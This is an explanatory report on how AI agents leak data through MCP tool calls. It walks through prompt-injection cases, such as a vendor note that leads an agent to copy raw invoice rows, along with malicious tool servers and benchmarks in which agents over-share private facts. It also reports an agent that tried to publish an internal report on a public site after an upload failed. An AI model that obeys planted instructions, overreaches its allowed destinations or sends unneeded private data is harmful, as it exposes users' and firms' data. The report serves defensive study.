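# How AI agents leak data through tool calls: sensitive arguments, unapproved tool servers and many small transfers

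## How an AI agent calls tools and where data can leave

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches the web, reads a mailbox or opens a ticket in a bug tracker. The agent uses a tool by issuing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its arguments, which are the values the function works on. The arguments go to the program that runs the tool, and that program often belongs to another company. A tool call can therefore send data to a party that should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration.

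Such leaks follow three patterns. An agent can include sensitive content in a call's arguments. It can call a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents) that the user's organisation never reviewed. It can also send data out in many small calls, each of which looks insignificant on its own. All three patterns use the same tool-calling mechanism, much of which is now standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. The project that maintains MCP reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released a new version of the standard in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

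### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calls tools. A program around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

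The prompt grows with each pass. In Codex, it starts with standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and a note on the working directory. The user's message follows, then every call and result, then the next message. All of this must fit in the context window, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take in and put out in one query. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. The prompt can therefore contain a customer record that the agent fetched early on, a web page that a stranger wrote and the user's own instructions, and the model draws on all of them when it writes the arguments of the next call.

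### Hosts, clients and tool servers

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the tool servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop. It keeps the conversation and connects to the model. For each tool server, the host creates one client, which exchanges messages only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This keeps a server's operator from collecting conversations wholesale, but the model writes the tool arguments with the whole conversation in its prompt, so those arguments can still carry parts of the conversation to the server.

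A client can ask a server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The sample entry in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather lookup with one required argument, `location`, a string that should hold a city name or zip code. The host passes these entries to the model, so the model reads text written by whoever wrote the tool server.

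A schema like this one checks only the form of an argument, so a string field can hold "Austin" or three paragraphs of a contract. Developers can write stricter schemas but often don't. In the official Model Context Protocol tutorial, *Build an MCP server*, the TypeScript weather server accepts only a two-character state code, while the Python version of the same tool accepts any string.

Tool servers can be local or remote. The client starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and communicates with it through standard input and output, so their messages never cross the network. A remote server receives each message as a web request. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, identifies the main danger of local servers as the code they execute on the user's machine, and that of remote servers as access to data. But local servers can access data too. According to Model Context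 Protocol's *Security best practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so unless someone confines it, it may read the user's files and open its own network connections. Codex does not confine local servers. Its sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the agent's own shell tool, according to Bolin.

### One weather lookup in three forms

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to pack a coat for Austin. In *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, Gerstenhaber and Johnson follow such a call from a decision in the client, to a message on the network, to a function that runs on the server.

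After the model returns the tool name `get_weather` and the value "Austin", the call is still in the client, where a person could look at it and stop it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users the inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and always let a human refuse the call. Clients don't have to follow these recommendations, and Beretta and colleagues observe that people who use agents now give tool calls blanket approval.

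The call travels over the network as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website. Its body is in JSON-RPC, a text format for asking another program to run a named function. The message below adapts Gerstenhaber and Johnson's example, with arrows marking the fields that matter for leaks.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com            <- who receives the data
Authorization: Bearer (token)      <- credential
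Mcp-Name: get_weather              <- which tool
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": {
      "location": "Austin"         <- DATA, chosen by the model
    },
    "_meta": { ... }               <- client software and version
  }
}
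```

Most of this message is delivery information. The headers that begin with "Mcp" help network equipment recognise and route the call, and the `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The arguments hold the content of the call. Gerstenhaber and Johnson rate them the most sensitive part of the message because they can include search queries, source code or customer data.

Some features of the Model Context Protocol specification can put data in less obvious places. A tool server may mark an argument to be copied into a header, where equipment along the route can read it without parsing the body. The specification advises against this for passwords and personal data. A server may also respond to a call by requesting more information, such as the user's GitHub name, and the client then repeats the call with the reply in an additional field. Because the protocol has no sessions,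 a server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model an identifier to send back as an argument. On a server without login, that identifier works like a key, so a harmless-looking argument may be a credential.

The server checks the call's arguments against the tool's schema and runs the function the call names. In the Model Context Protocol tutorial, the forecast function takes a latitude and longitude, sends them to the US National Weather Service to find the right forecast, fetches that forecast with another request and returns the next few forecast periods as text. The host adds this text to the prompt and calls the model again.

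### The exits

The most obvious way for data to leave is through a tool call's arguments, which exist to pass values to someone else's program. The destination address is easier to overlook. Data can be added after the site's name, and the request delivers it whether or not the page exists. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

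Data can also leave through logs. A tool server's operator can record every call with its arguments, and the user does not control how long the operator keeps those records or who reads them. Local servers also write logs, which the Model Context Protocol allows the client to capture or forward. According to the protocol's specification, clients should also log tool use for audits. This is sensible, but logs that include the arguments are another copy of the data to protect.

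Finally, the server can make its own calls to other services. The tutorial's weather server is local, so its messages to and from the agent don't cross the network. But the server sends the user's coordinates to the Weather Service in the URL of its request. The TypeScript version rounds them to four decimal places, which locates a person to within about eleven metres north to south. Someone monitoring the network would see a request to a weather site but no MCP messages. This call is harmless and necessary, but the agent cannot detect what other calls a server makes.

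### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Text written by people other than the user can change which tool the model calls and what it sends. Prompt injection happens when the model reads such text and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the system. Agents are especially vulnerable to it because they read so much text written by strangers.

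Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C thinks the analogy is dangerous because a language model has no such separation to enforce and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label passages, and the interface that Codex uses ranks them, with system instructions above the user's messages. The ranking changes how much weight a passage should get, but the model can still follow a low-ranked one. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

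An older term for a program in this position is "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

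Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user, and to its lack of any means to keep them apart. The remedy was to hand the compiler each file together with the permission to write it, so that a user's file came with only the user's permission. An agent has the same trouble in a worse form. It holds the user's access to mail and documents while taking direction from whatever text enters the prompt, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable repair exists for them. (MCP's Model Context Protocol security guidance also uses "confused deputy" for something narrower, a login flaw through which an attacker exploits consent that a user gave earlier. Developers can fix that one.)

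### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. The weather tool on its own gives an agent no private files or mail to steal. A mailbox tool that can both read and send mail meets all three conditions by itself, since anyone can write to the mailbox. GitHub's official MCP server also met all three, because it could read issues that strangers had filed in public projects, read private projects, and publish what it found there in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.

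Vendors have fixed most of the reported cases, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That works when the vendor chose the product's tools. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can fix a combination the user chose.

The trifecta describes theft by injection and is too lenient as a general test for leaks. An agent with only private data and a way to send it out can still leak that data if the tool server is hostile or the model sends too much without any injected instruction.

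### Four causes of a leak

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of adversary: people who plant instructions in content, people who distribute compromised servers, and the agent itself when it oversteps its role. A leak can also start without an adversary, when an employee connects a convenient tool, so that case needs separate treatment.

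An outside attacker has no access to the agent, but can leave text where the agent will read it, such as in a support ticket or a shared document. Errico and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden prompts extract sensitive data.

A malicious tool server can collect data without a planted document, because users send it data during ordinary work. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark silently blind-copied every message to attackers. A malicious server can also request more data than its task requires. Beretta and colleagues wrote a code-formatting tool with an unnecessary argument for "context", and GitHub Copilot filled it with the project's file list, the contents of a file and the names of the other available tools.

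In over-disclosure, an agent sends a tool private data that neither the task nor the tool needs, such as a password it found while debugging, even though no attacker is involved. Errico and colleagues stress that such an agent makes well-formed calls and follows the available policies, so developers have no bug to find in the code.

An employee may need only a single line of configuration to connect an agent to a new tool server, as Gerstenhaber and Johnson note, and no engineer has to review the connection first. People in the industry call an unapproved tool server "shadow MCP". Even if the employee means well and the server's operator is honest, the data has gone to a party that the organisation never assessed. An honest operator can also leak data by accident, as when a bug in Asana's MCP server exposed data across different customers' accounts.

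A fix for one cause of leaks may not address another. Scanning incoming text for planted instructions will not stop an agent from over-sharing when the text contains none, and a more discreet model will not help when the tool server copies an email the user meant to send. Causes can also combine, as in the Postmark leak, which required both a malicious publisher and people willing to install an unofficial server.

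## Three leak patterns and why checks on single calls miss them

Each leak pattern breaks a different rule, so a person or program needs different information to detect each one. Judging an argument requires knowing what the value is for and who will receive it. Judging a destination requires the organisation's list of approved tool servers. A leak spread across many small calls can be detected only with a record of the earlier calls. A per-call check, which judges one tool call without using earlier ones, can use the purpose, the recipient and the list, but not that record.

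### What an observer has to know

Whether an argument leaks data depends on the task. A home address belongs in a call to a courier's tool but not in a call to a weather tool. Privacy researchers call this contextual integrity. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asking whether a flow of information suits its context, instead of classifying the data or the recipient alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, applies the same reasoning to software. Pushing code to the team's shared repository is routine, but pushing private code to a public repository is a leak.

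An unapproved tool server is easier to define. The observer checks the server against a list and doesn't have to read the arguments. Every call to an unlisted server breaks the rule, even a weather lookup that contains only the word "Austin". But someone has to maintain the list, and each call has to pass through a point where its server can be checked. Network equipment can't check calls to a local server.

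Earlier calls matter because they show how much data an agent has retrieved and where the data it sends came from. Looking up a customer record is a support agent's job, but 5,000 lookups can copy the customer database. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the problem of origin with an invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it by copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer needs to know about the earlier copying to see that the email breaks the user's instruction.

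Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which is evident from the call and its arguments. The boundary between the two depends on how much a check can read. A program that opened the attachment and knew the user's restriction might recognise the raw rows, but a reviewer cannot if the prompt shows only the file name.

### One task that leaks in all three ways

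Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to convert 400 supplier invoices into euros. The agent uses a currency converter that the clerk found online and connected without asking anyone. The converter needs an amount, a currency and a date, but its schema also has an optional notes field. To keep track of the invoices, the agent fills this field with each supplier's name and bank account number. By the end of the task, the converter's operator has a list of the firm's suppliers with their bank account numbers and invoice amounts.

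Someone who knew the task could spot the problem in a single call, because converting a currency doesn't require an account number. Someone with the list of approved servers could stop the first call without reading it. But if the agent only switched to an approved converter, that converter would still receive the account numbers, and if the agent only removed the account numbers, the unapproved converter would still receive the amounts.

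If the firm had approved the converter and the agent had left the notes empty, each call would contain only an amount, a currency and a date, which reveal little on their own. But all 400 together would give the converter's operator a fairly good picture of the firm's foreign spending. Checking each call separately can't show whether that matters, because it depends on the whole series.

### How public threat lists divide the same ground

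OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, has a Top 10 for MCP that is still in beta. MCP09, "Shadow MCP Servers", covers unapproved servers. MCP10, "Context Injection & Over-Sharing", is mainly about information leaking through context that several tasks, users or agents share, rather than through sensitive arguments. Microsoft's *MCP10*, a guide to the entry, gives the example of a server that confuses two customers' sessions and shows one company's sales data to the other, even though the agent has put nothing improper in an argument.

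Shared context can lead to an argument leak, though, when information from one server's response stays in the context window and ends up in a request to another server. Acharya and Gupta (2026) call this "context bleed" in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. MCP10 therefore overlaps with the argument pattern but is not identical to it.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, has a closer match. Technique AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", describes an adversary encoding sensitive information in a tool's input parameters and sending it to an inbox, document or server the adversary controls. MITRE labels the technique's maturity "Realized", while other techniques are labelled "Demonstrated" or "Feasible". The definition requires an adversary, so it would not cover over-disclosure that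 nobody is exploiting, such as the clerk's use of the converter if its operator were honest.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems. MCP-24, "Data Exfiltration via Tool Output", is closest to the sequence pattern. Shen and colleagues observe that each operation in such a leak appears legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals it. MCP-17 covers chains of individually harmless tools, and MCP-25 covers harmless facts that become sensitive in combination, such as a calendar appointment and a location that together reveal a visit to a cancer specialist. These entries overlap considerably. The paper illustrates both MCP-17 and MCP-24 with an agent that reads a user's cloud credentials and posts them in a GitHub issue, so two security teams could file the same incident under different numbers.

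| Leak pattern | What the observer must know | OWASP | MITRE | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive arguments | Purpose and recipient of the value | MCP10, in part | AML.T0086, if there is an adversary | MCP-24, in part |
| Unapproved tool server | List of approved servers | MCP09 | AML.T0110 (tool poisoning), if the server is malicious | MCP-18 |
| Many small calls | History of calls | No separate entry | AML.TA0010 (exfiltration), which mentions size limits on transmissions | MCP-24, with MCP-17 and MCP-25 |

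The lists differ most over the meaning of "shadow server". OWASP describes servers that developers, research teams or data scientists set up for convenience, outside the organisation's security governance and often with default credentials. Shen and colleagues define MCP-18 as unauthorised or hidden servers, often set up "by attackers who have gained initial access". Most of their scenarios involve an intruder who uses the server to steal credentials or explore the network, but their examples also include a developer who adds a server without approval.

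In the main scenario in Microsoft's *MCP09*, a data science team puts a server on the public internet for a conference demonstration and forgets about it. Three months later, an outside researcher finds it and discovers that it holds credentials for internal databases. Here strangers can get into a server the company owns, whereas the clerk's agent sends company data to a server that belongs to someone else. *MCP09* also includes the clerk's case, under unapproved servers that users connect to their clients.

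The differences affect where a defender should look. A scan of the company's own network could find the forgotten demonstration server, but not a converter running on another company's machines. An intruder may be hiding a server, while an employee in a hurry usually isn't. A published count of shadow servers is hard to interpret unless the publisher explains which kinds it counted.

### The usual checks on a single call

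Permissions are the oldest kind of per-call check. A system may grant them by role, by attributes such as department, or tool by tool. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that all of these methods evaluate each request in isolation, even though the safety of one action depends on the actions before it. Permissions can keep an agent out of a payroll database it has no reason to open. But if an agent is allowed both to read confidential documents and to send external messages, no single permission forbids doing one after the other.

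Schema validation checks whether a call's arguments have the form the tool expects. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends checking every call against well-defined schemas, expected ranges and the context in which the tool will process the data. This catches malformed requests, but the agent in the converter example makes well-formed ones, because a bank account number is valid text for a notes field. Removing the notes field from the schema would stop that leak.

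The NSA also advises checking for excessive sizes. A limit on argument length can stop an agent from pasting an entire contract into a search query, but it does little to protect short secrets or database records, which are usually short too.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing data for sensitive content such as card numbers and keys. The NSA recommends DLP or a filtering proxy for connections to outside parties. These tools have to be able to read the call, and Shen and colleagues warn that agents often evade network DLP systems that don't inspect the contents of MCP's JSON-RPC messages. A diagnosis or a merger plan written in ordinary prose is harder to detect than a card number because it has no recognisable format. An agent can also split a key across several calls, so that no single argument matches the pattern for a key.

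An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a call. It works less well in practice than in theory, where it should be the best per-call check for judging arguments because the user knows what the task was.

Organisations usually need several of these checks because each covers only part of the problem. Acharya and Gupta mapped twelve published MCP defences against 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34% of the threats. That figure comes from comparing categories on paper, so it doesn't measure how many real attacks each defence would stop.

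### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no when the question seems worth their time.

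Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. The low stakes wouldn't explain the decline over a session, since they were the same throughout.

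Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. Automatic approval played a role in 80 cases and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. An uninformative prompt can be useless even to someone who reads it. For example, one asked for permission to run a setup script without showing what the script would do. The study only includes cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't measure how often approval fails.

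Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt and gave each person twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
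| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with relevant earlier steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell as the prompts gave more information. It is uncertain whether linking the steps helped more than listing them in order. After adjustment, linking them gave 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

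People may do worse than this in ordinary work. Each participant made only twelve decisions, which left little time to grow tired, and half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept participants alert. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompt. The more informative prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, so showing one for every call would demand more attention from users, who already run out of it.

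### Why a rule without memory cannot tell the calls apart

Even a reviewer who never got tired could not detect a pattern across calls if the prompt showed only the current one, and a program would have the same limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) defines a stateless policy as one that depends only on the information supplied with the request, such as who is asking, what action they want and which resource it affects. Such a policy can cap the current transfer of money but cannot take earlier ones into account, so a €1,000 cap would allow fifty transfers of €1,000 each.

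The same reasoning applies to data. Let *x* be everything a per-call check takes as input: the agent's identity, the tool server, the tool, the arguments and any fixed policy. The check is a function *f*(*x*) that returns "allow" or "refuse". Since *x* contains nothing about earlier calls, the result is the same every time *x* occurs.

Suppose a leak consists of the calls *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and each of them also occurs in legitimate work. A check that examines each call separately can't block any of these calls in the leak without also blocking the same call in legitimate work.

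Adding more rules that read only *x* doesn't change this, because any combination of them is still a function of *x*. Random spot checks don't help either, because a check that flags *x* one time in a hundred does so at the same rate whether the call is part of a leak or honest work.

A per-call check can stop the leak, but only by also blocking some legitimate calls, which is sometimes acceptable. If employees need a certain kind of call only twice a year, the organisation could refuse it and have them ask an administrator. That isn't realistic for a customer lookup that the support team makes all day.

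*Sapien* (2026) gives an example in which knowing the task isn't enough to write a suitable per-call rule. A user tells an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The tightest list of permitted tools contains one for listing transactions and one for sending money, which still lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Rules written in advance can't restrict the arguments to the right recipient and amount, because the agent learns these only when it reads the transactions. A policy with memory can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount found in last week's payments.

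### What a flag is worth

A long leak might seem to give even a weak filter plenty of chances. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of calls, and an agent copies a customer database in 5,000 lookups that look the same as ordinary ones. Each lookup has a 99.9% chance of passing. If the flags are independent of one another, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

So the filter will almost certainly flag the leak at some point. But suppose the organisation's agents also make a million legitimate calls in the same period. The filter flags about 1,000 of those and about 5 of the leak's 5,000 lookups, and the flags look identical. An analyst who picks one of the 1,005 flags at random has about a 0.5% chance of picking one from the leak. Picking a call at random from the whole log gives the same chance, because the leak's lookups make up about 0.5% of all 1,005,000 calls. A flag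 is therefore no evidence that a call belongs to the leak.

Changing the filter's sensitivity doesn't help. At a flag rate of 1%, the leak produces about 50 flags, but honest work produces about 10,000. At 0.01%, honest work produces about 100, but the chance of flagging the leak even once drops to 39%. In both cases, the leak accounts for about 0.5% of the expected flags.

A flag becomes informative when calls in a leak trigger it more often than legitimate calls do. If the filter flagged 1% of the leak's lookups and 0.1% of legitimate calls, about 50 of 1,050 flags would come from the leak. That is nearly 5%, a tenfold improvement and perhaps enough to justify an investigation. But the filter can't achieve this here because the two kinds of call look the same.

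The independence assumption also overstates the filter's chance of catching the leak. Lookups that differ only in the customer number are so similar that a pattern matcher may well flag all of them or none. If it flags all of them, it also flags the support team's lookups.

An analyst might notice that five flags came from the same agent within an hour. That would be real evidence, but finding it requires comparing calls over time, which a per-call check cannot do. Counting the lookups themselves with a cumulative counter would be simpler. An agent that normally makes 50 lookups a day and suddenly makes 5,000 stands out even if no call is flagged.

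### When a single call is enough

The no-memory argument applies only when every call in the leak also occurs in honest work, and many leaks include at least one call that doesn't. Anthropic reports that Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the call and prompted the user for a decision. A public site was the wrong destination for an internal report, whatever the agent had done earlier.

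Unapproved tool servers are also an easy case, because if the call passes through a check that has the allowlist, the check can refuse the first call, and the call history would not improve the decision. Sensitive arguments vary more. A filter can recognise a private key in a weather lookup from the text alone, but it needs the task and the recipient to tell whether a home address is a leak. With that information, it can often decide from one call.

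Defenders can also change which calls agents make in honest work. If the support team never needs to email anyone outside the company, an administrator can remove that ability from its agents and refuse every attempt. Honest work then no longer includes the call, so a rule that checks each call without remembering earlier ones is enough. Another approach is to attach a provenance label to a value, which records where the value came from and stays with it, so that part of the history is visible in the current call. The first approach removes a capability that someone may later need, and the second requires software that keeps the labels accurate.

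People can still miss a fault that is visible in the call. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants with the full log approved 10 of 40 requests that contained a local violation, and those with the linked version approved 7 of 40. When a program can reliably recognise the fault, such as a server that isn't on the allowlist, there is little reason to leave the decision to an approval prompt.

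## How sensitive data gets into tool arguments

When a model writes a tool call, it often includes private details that the tool doesn't need, as the accounts clerk's agent did with the currency converter. This happens partly because of how models work and partly because of how developers design tools.

### Why models include too much

Developers train models to complete tasks. If an agent leaves out a detail that a tool needs, the task fails and the user notices, but an unneeded detail doesn't stop the task from succeeding and probably goes unnoticed. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) attribute over-disclosure to this pressure to complete tasks. They infer this from the behaviour of existing models, not from an experiment on training.

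Models may also be poor judges of what a task requires. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li looked for the least detail a user could give without getting a worse answer. Someone who wants an itinerary for Brazil, for example, can write "a city in the US" instead of "Boston". GPT-5 still did well with 85.7% of the sensitive details redacted, while a very small model could do without only 19.3%. But when models had to predict which details they could do without, they kept too much, because they tended to make details vaguer instead of removing them. The study tested prompts, not tool calls, but an agent filling in an argument has to make much the same judgement.

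The prompt doesn't restrict a private detail to one recipient, so a phone number that the user gave for a delivery is still available when the model fills in a restaurant search. Missing information can also cause problems, because it drives agents to more sensitive sources that they aren't authorised to use, according to *GapLeak* (2026).

Tool schemas then give the agent places to put these details. Shayesteh and Wilson (2026) examined 2,344 specifications for Actions, the outside tools that developers can add to customised versions of ChatGPT, and found that 36.9% had at least one loosely constrained free-text argument, such as `query`, `notes` or `context`. Fu and Fu (2026) cite this figure in *ArguShield* as a reason why over-disclosure is so easy. A free-text field does not leak data by itself, and a search tool needs one for its query. But each such field is an opportunity for a leak,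 and an agent with several Actions has many of them. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) describes how the agent processes all their specifications in one context window. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, also trace unnecessary data sharing mainly to tools that handle data too broadly.

### A hospital name in a weather lookup

Some arguments reveal private facts without stating them. In an example from Li and Xu, a user asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent puts the hospital's full name and street address in the weather tool's `location` argument. The forecast requires only a city and a date, and the extra detail lets the tool's operator guess that the user has cancer.

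A pattern-matching data loss prevention (DLP) filter might catch a street address or postcode but would miss a hospital's name, which is sensitive only because of what it implies about the person asking. Even an agent whose model runs entirely on the user's own hardware can leak this way when it calls an outside tool. USENIX's *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* describes a setup that guards against this by filtering outgoing requests on a Raspberry Pi, a small home computer.

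Some tasks require a revealing argument. An agent looking for an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting has to name Alcoholics Anonymous, but it doesn't have to add the user's home address, as the agent does in another of Li and Xu's examples. The name of the town would probably be enough.

### How often agents over-share

Li and Xu gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B 20 everyday tasks that used weather, calendar, search, email and map tools. They marked in advance which private details each task needed, then ran each task once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a privacy instruction. With the ordinary prompt, 81–88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. When the task was to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks".

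These models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The sample was also small. Li and Xu chose requests that naturally contained personal information, so the results don't show how often agents over-share in ordinary use, where many requests contain nothing private.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and the code-collaboration site GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, an email thread or notes that mixed useful information with irrelevant private facts. In one task, an agent asked to comment on a proposed code change also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge each task, counting it as a leak if the agent typed any of the irrelevant facts into the site. Leak rates ranged from about 10% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet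 to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Every agent completed fewer than half of the tasks, so some may have avoided leaks because they got stuck.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in about 10% of tasks in AgentDAM but over-shared in 87.5% of its calls in Li and Xu's study. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The private facts in AgentDAM were background material with little connection to the job, while in Li and Xu's study they were often part of the request itself, like the oncologist in the weather question.

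In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition that includes what an agent clicks. They tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, running each of 180 tasks with three OpenAI models and two agent frameworks, for a total of 1,080 runs. Suppose a recently divorced user with diabetes wants glucose test strips. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking a filter for divorced people. A click is a tool call too, with the chosen page element as its argument. Disclosure can also be implicit, as when the agent searches for products for a "single mom".

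On Amazon, GPT-4o with the Browser-Use framework explicitly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text. Roh and colleagues conclude that agents leak about five times as much through behaviour as through text, but on eBay the same agent leaked 28 times through navigation and 58 times through text. Most of the implicit leaks on Amazon were typed, and including implicit leaks brings the Amazon totals to 950 through navigation and 507 through text. A filter that reads only typed text would still miss many disclosures.

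### What newer models do

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*. They tested nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,150 business tasks that each required several tools. A simulated business system recorded the arguments that each tool received. For every task, the researchers specified which private facts each tool needed. Let *A*(*p*, *t*) be 1 if tool *t* needs fact *p*, and 0 if it doesn't. A leak occurs whenever the agent sends *p* to *t* and *A*(*p*, *t*) = 0, even if it paraphrases the fact. The over-disclosure rate is

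(unneeded facts the agent sent) ÷ (unneeded facts it could have sent),

with both numbers added up over all the calls.

For example, a patient's clinic visit might involve seven facts. The payment tool needs the name, insurance type and last digits of the card, but not the phone number, symptom, medication pickup number or visit status. If the agent mentions the symptom in the payment note, it has sent one of the four unneeded facts, a leak rate of 25% for that call.

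On the 1,150 tasks that Hu and colleagues wrote themselves, models sent between 16.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 28.6% (GLM 5.1) of the unneeded facts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both sent close to 18.5%. On the 1,000 tasks adapted from existing tests, the range was 10.2% to 18.8%. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 had the highest score for completing the researchers' own tasks, 97.7 out of 100, but sent more than 27% of the unneeded facts.

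The rules behind these rates are strict, and the agents never saw them. In ambiguous cases, the researchers allowed a tool only the minimum data. Two annotators who relabelled a sample agreed on 93.1% of the decisions, so people can apply the rules consistently. But a real company might accept a customer's name in its ticket system, and many of the recipients were internal, such as another team's work queue. The benchmark therefore measures over-disclosure, only some of which would be exfiltration to an outside party.

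| Study | Tasks and models | What counts as a leak | Result without a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Xu | 20 everyday tasks, three models | A call with at least one unnecessary private detail | 81–88% of calls |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 web tasks, six models | A task in which the agent types an irrelevant private fact | 10–46% of tasks |
| Roh and colleagues | 180 shopping tasks, three models | Each irrelevant fact that an action reveals, including clicks | 1,087 explicit leaks by GPT-4o with Browser-Use on Amazon |
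| Hu and colleagues | 2,150 business tasks, nine models | Each private fact sent to a tool that doesn't need it | 10–29% of the unneeded facts |

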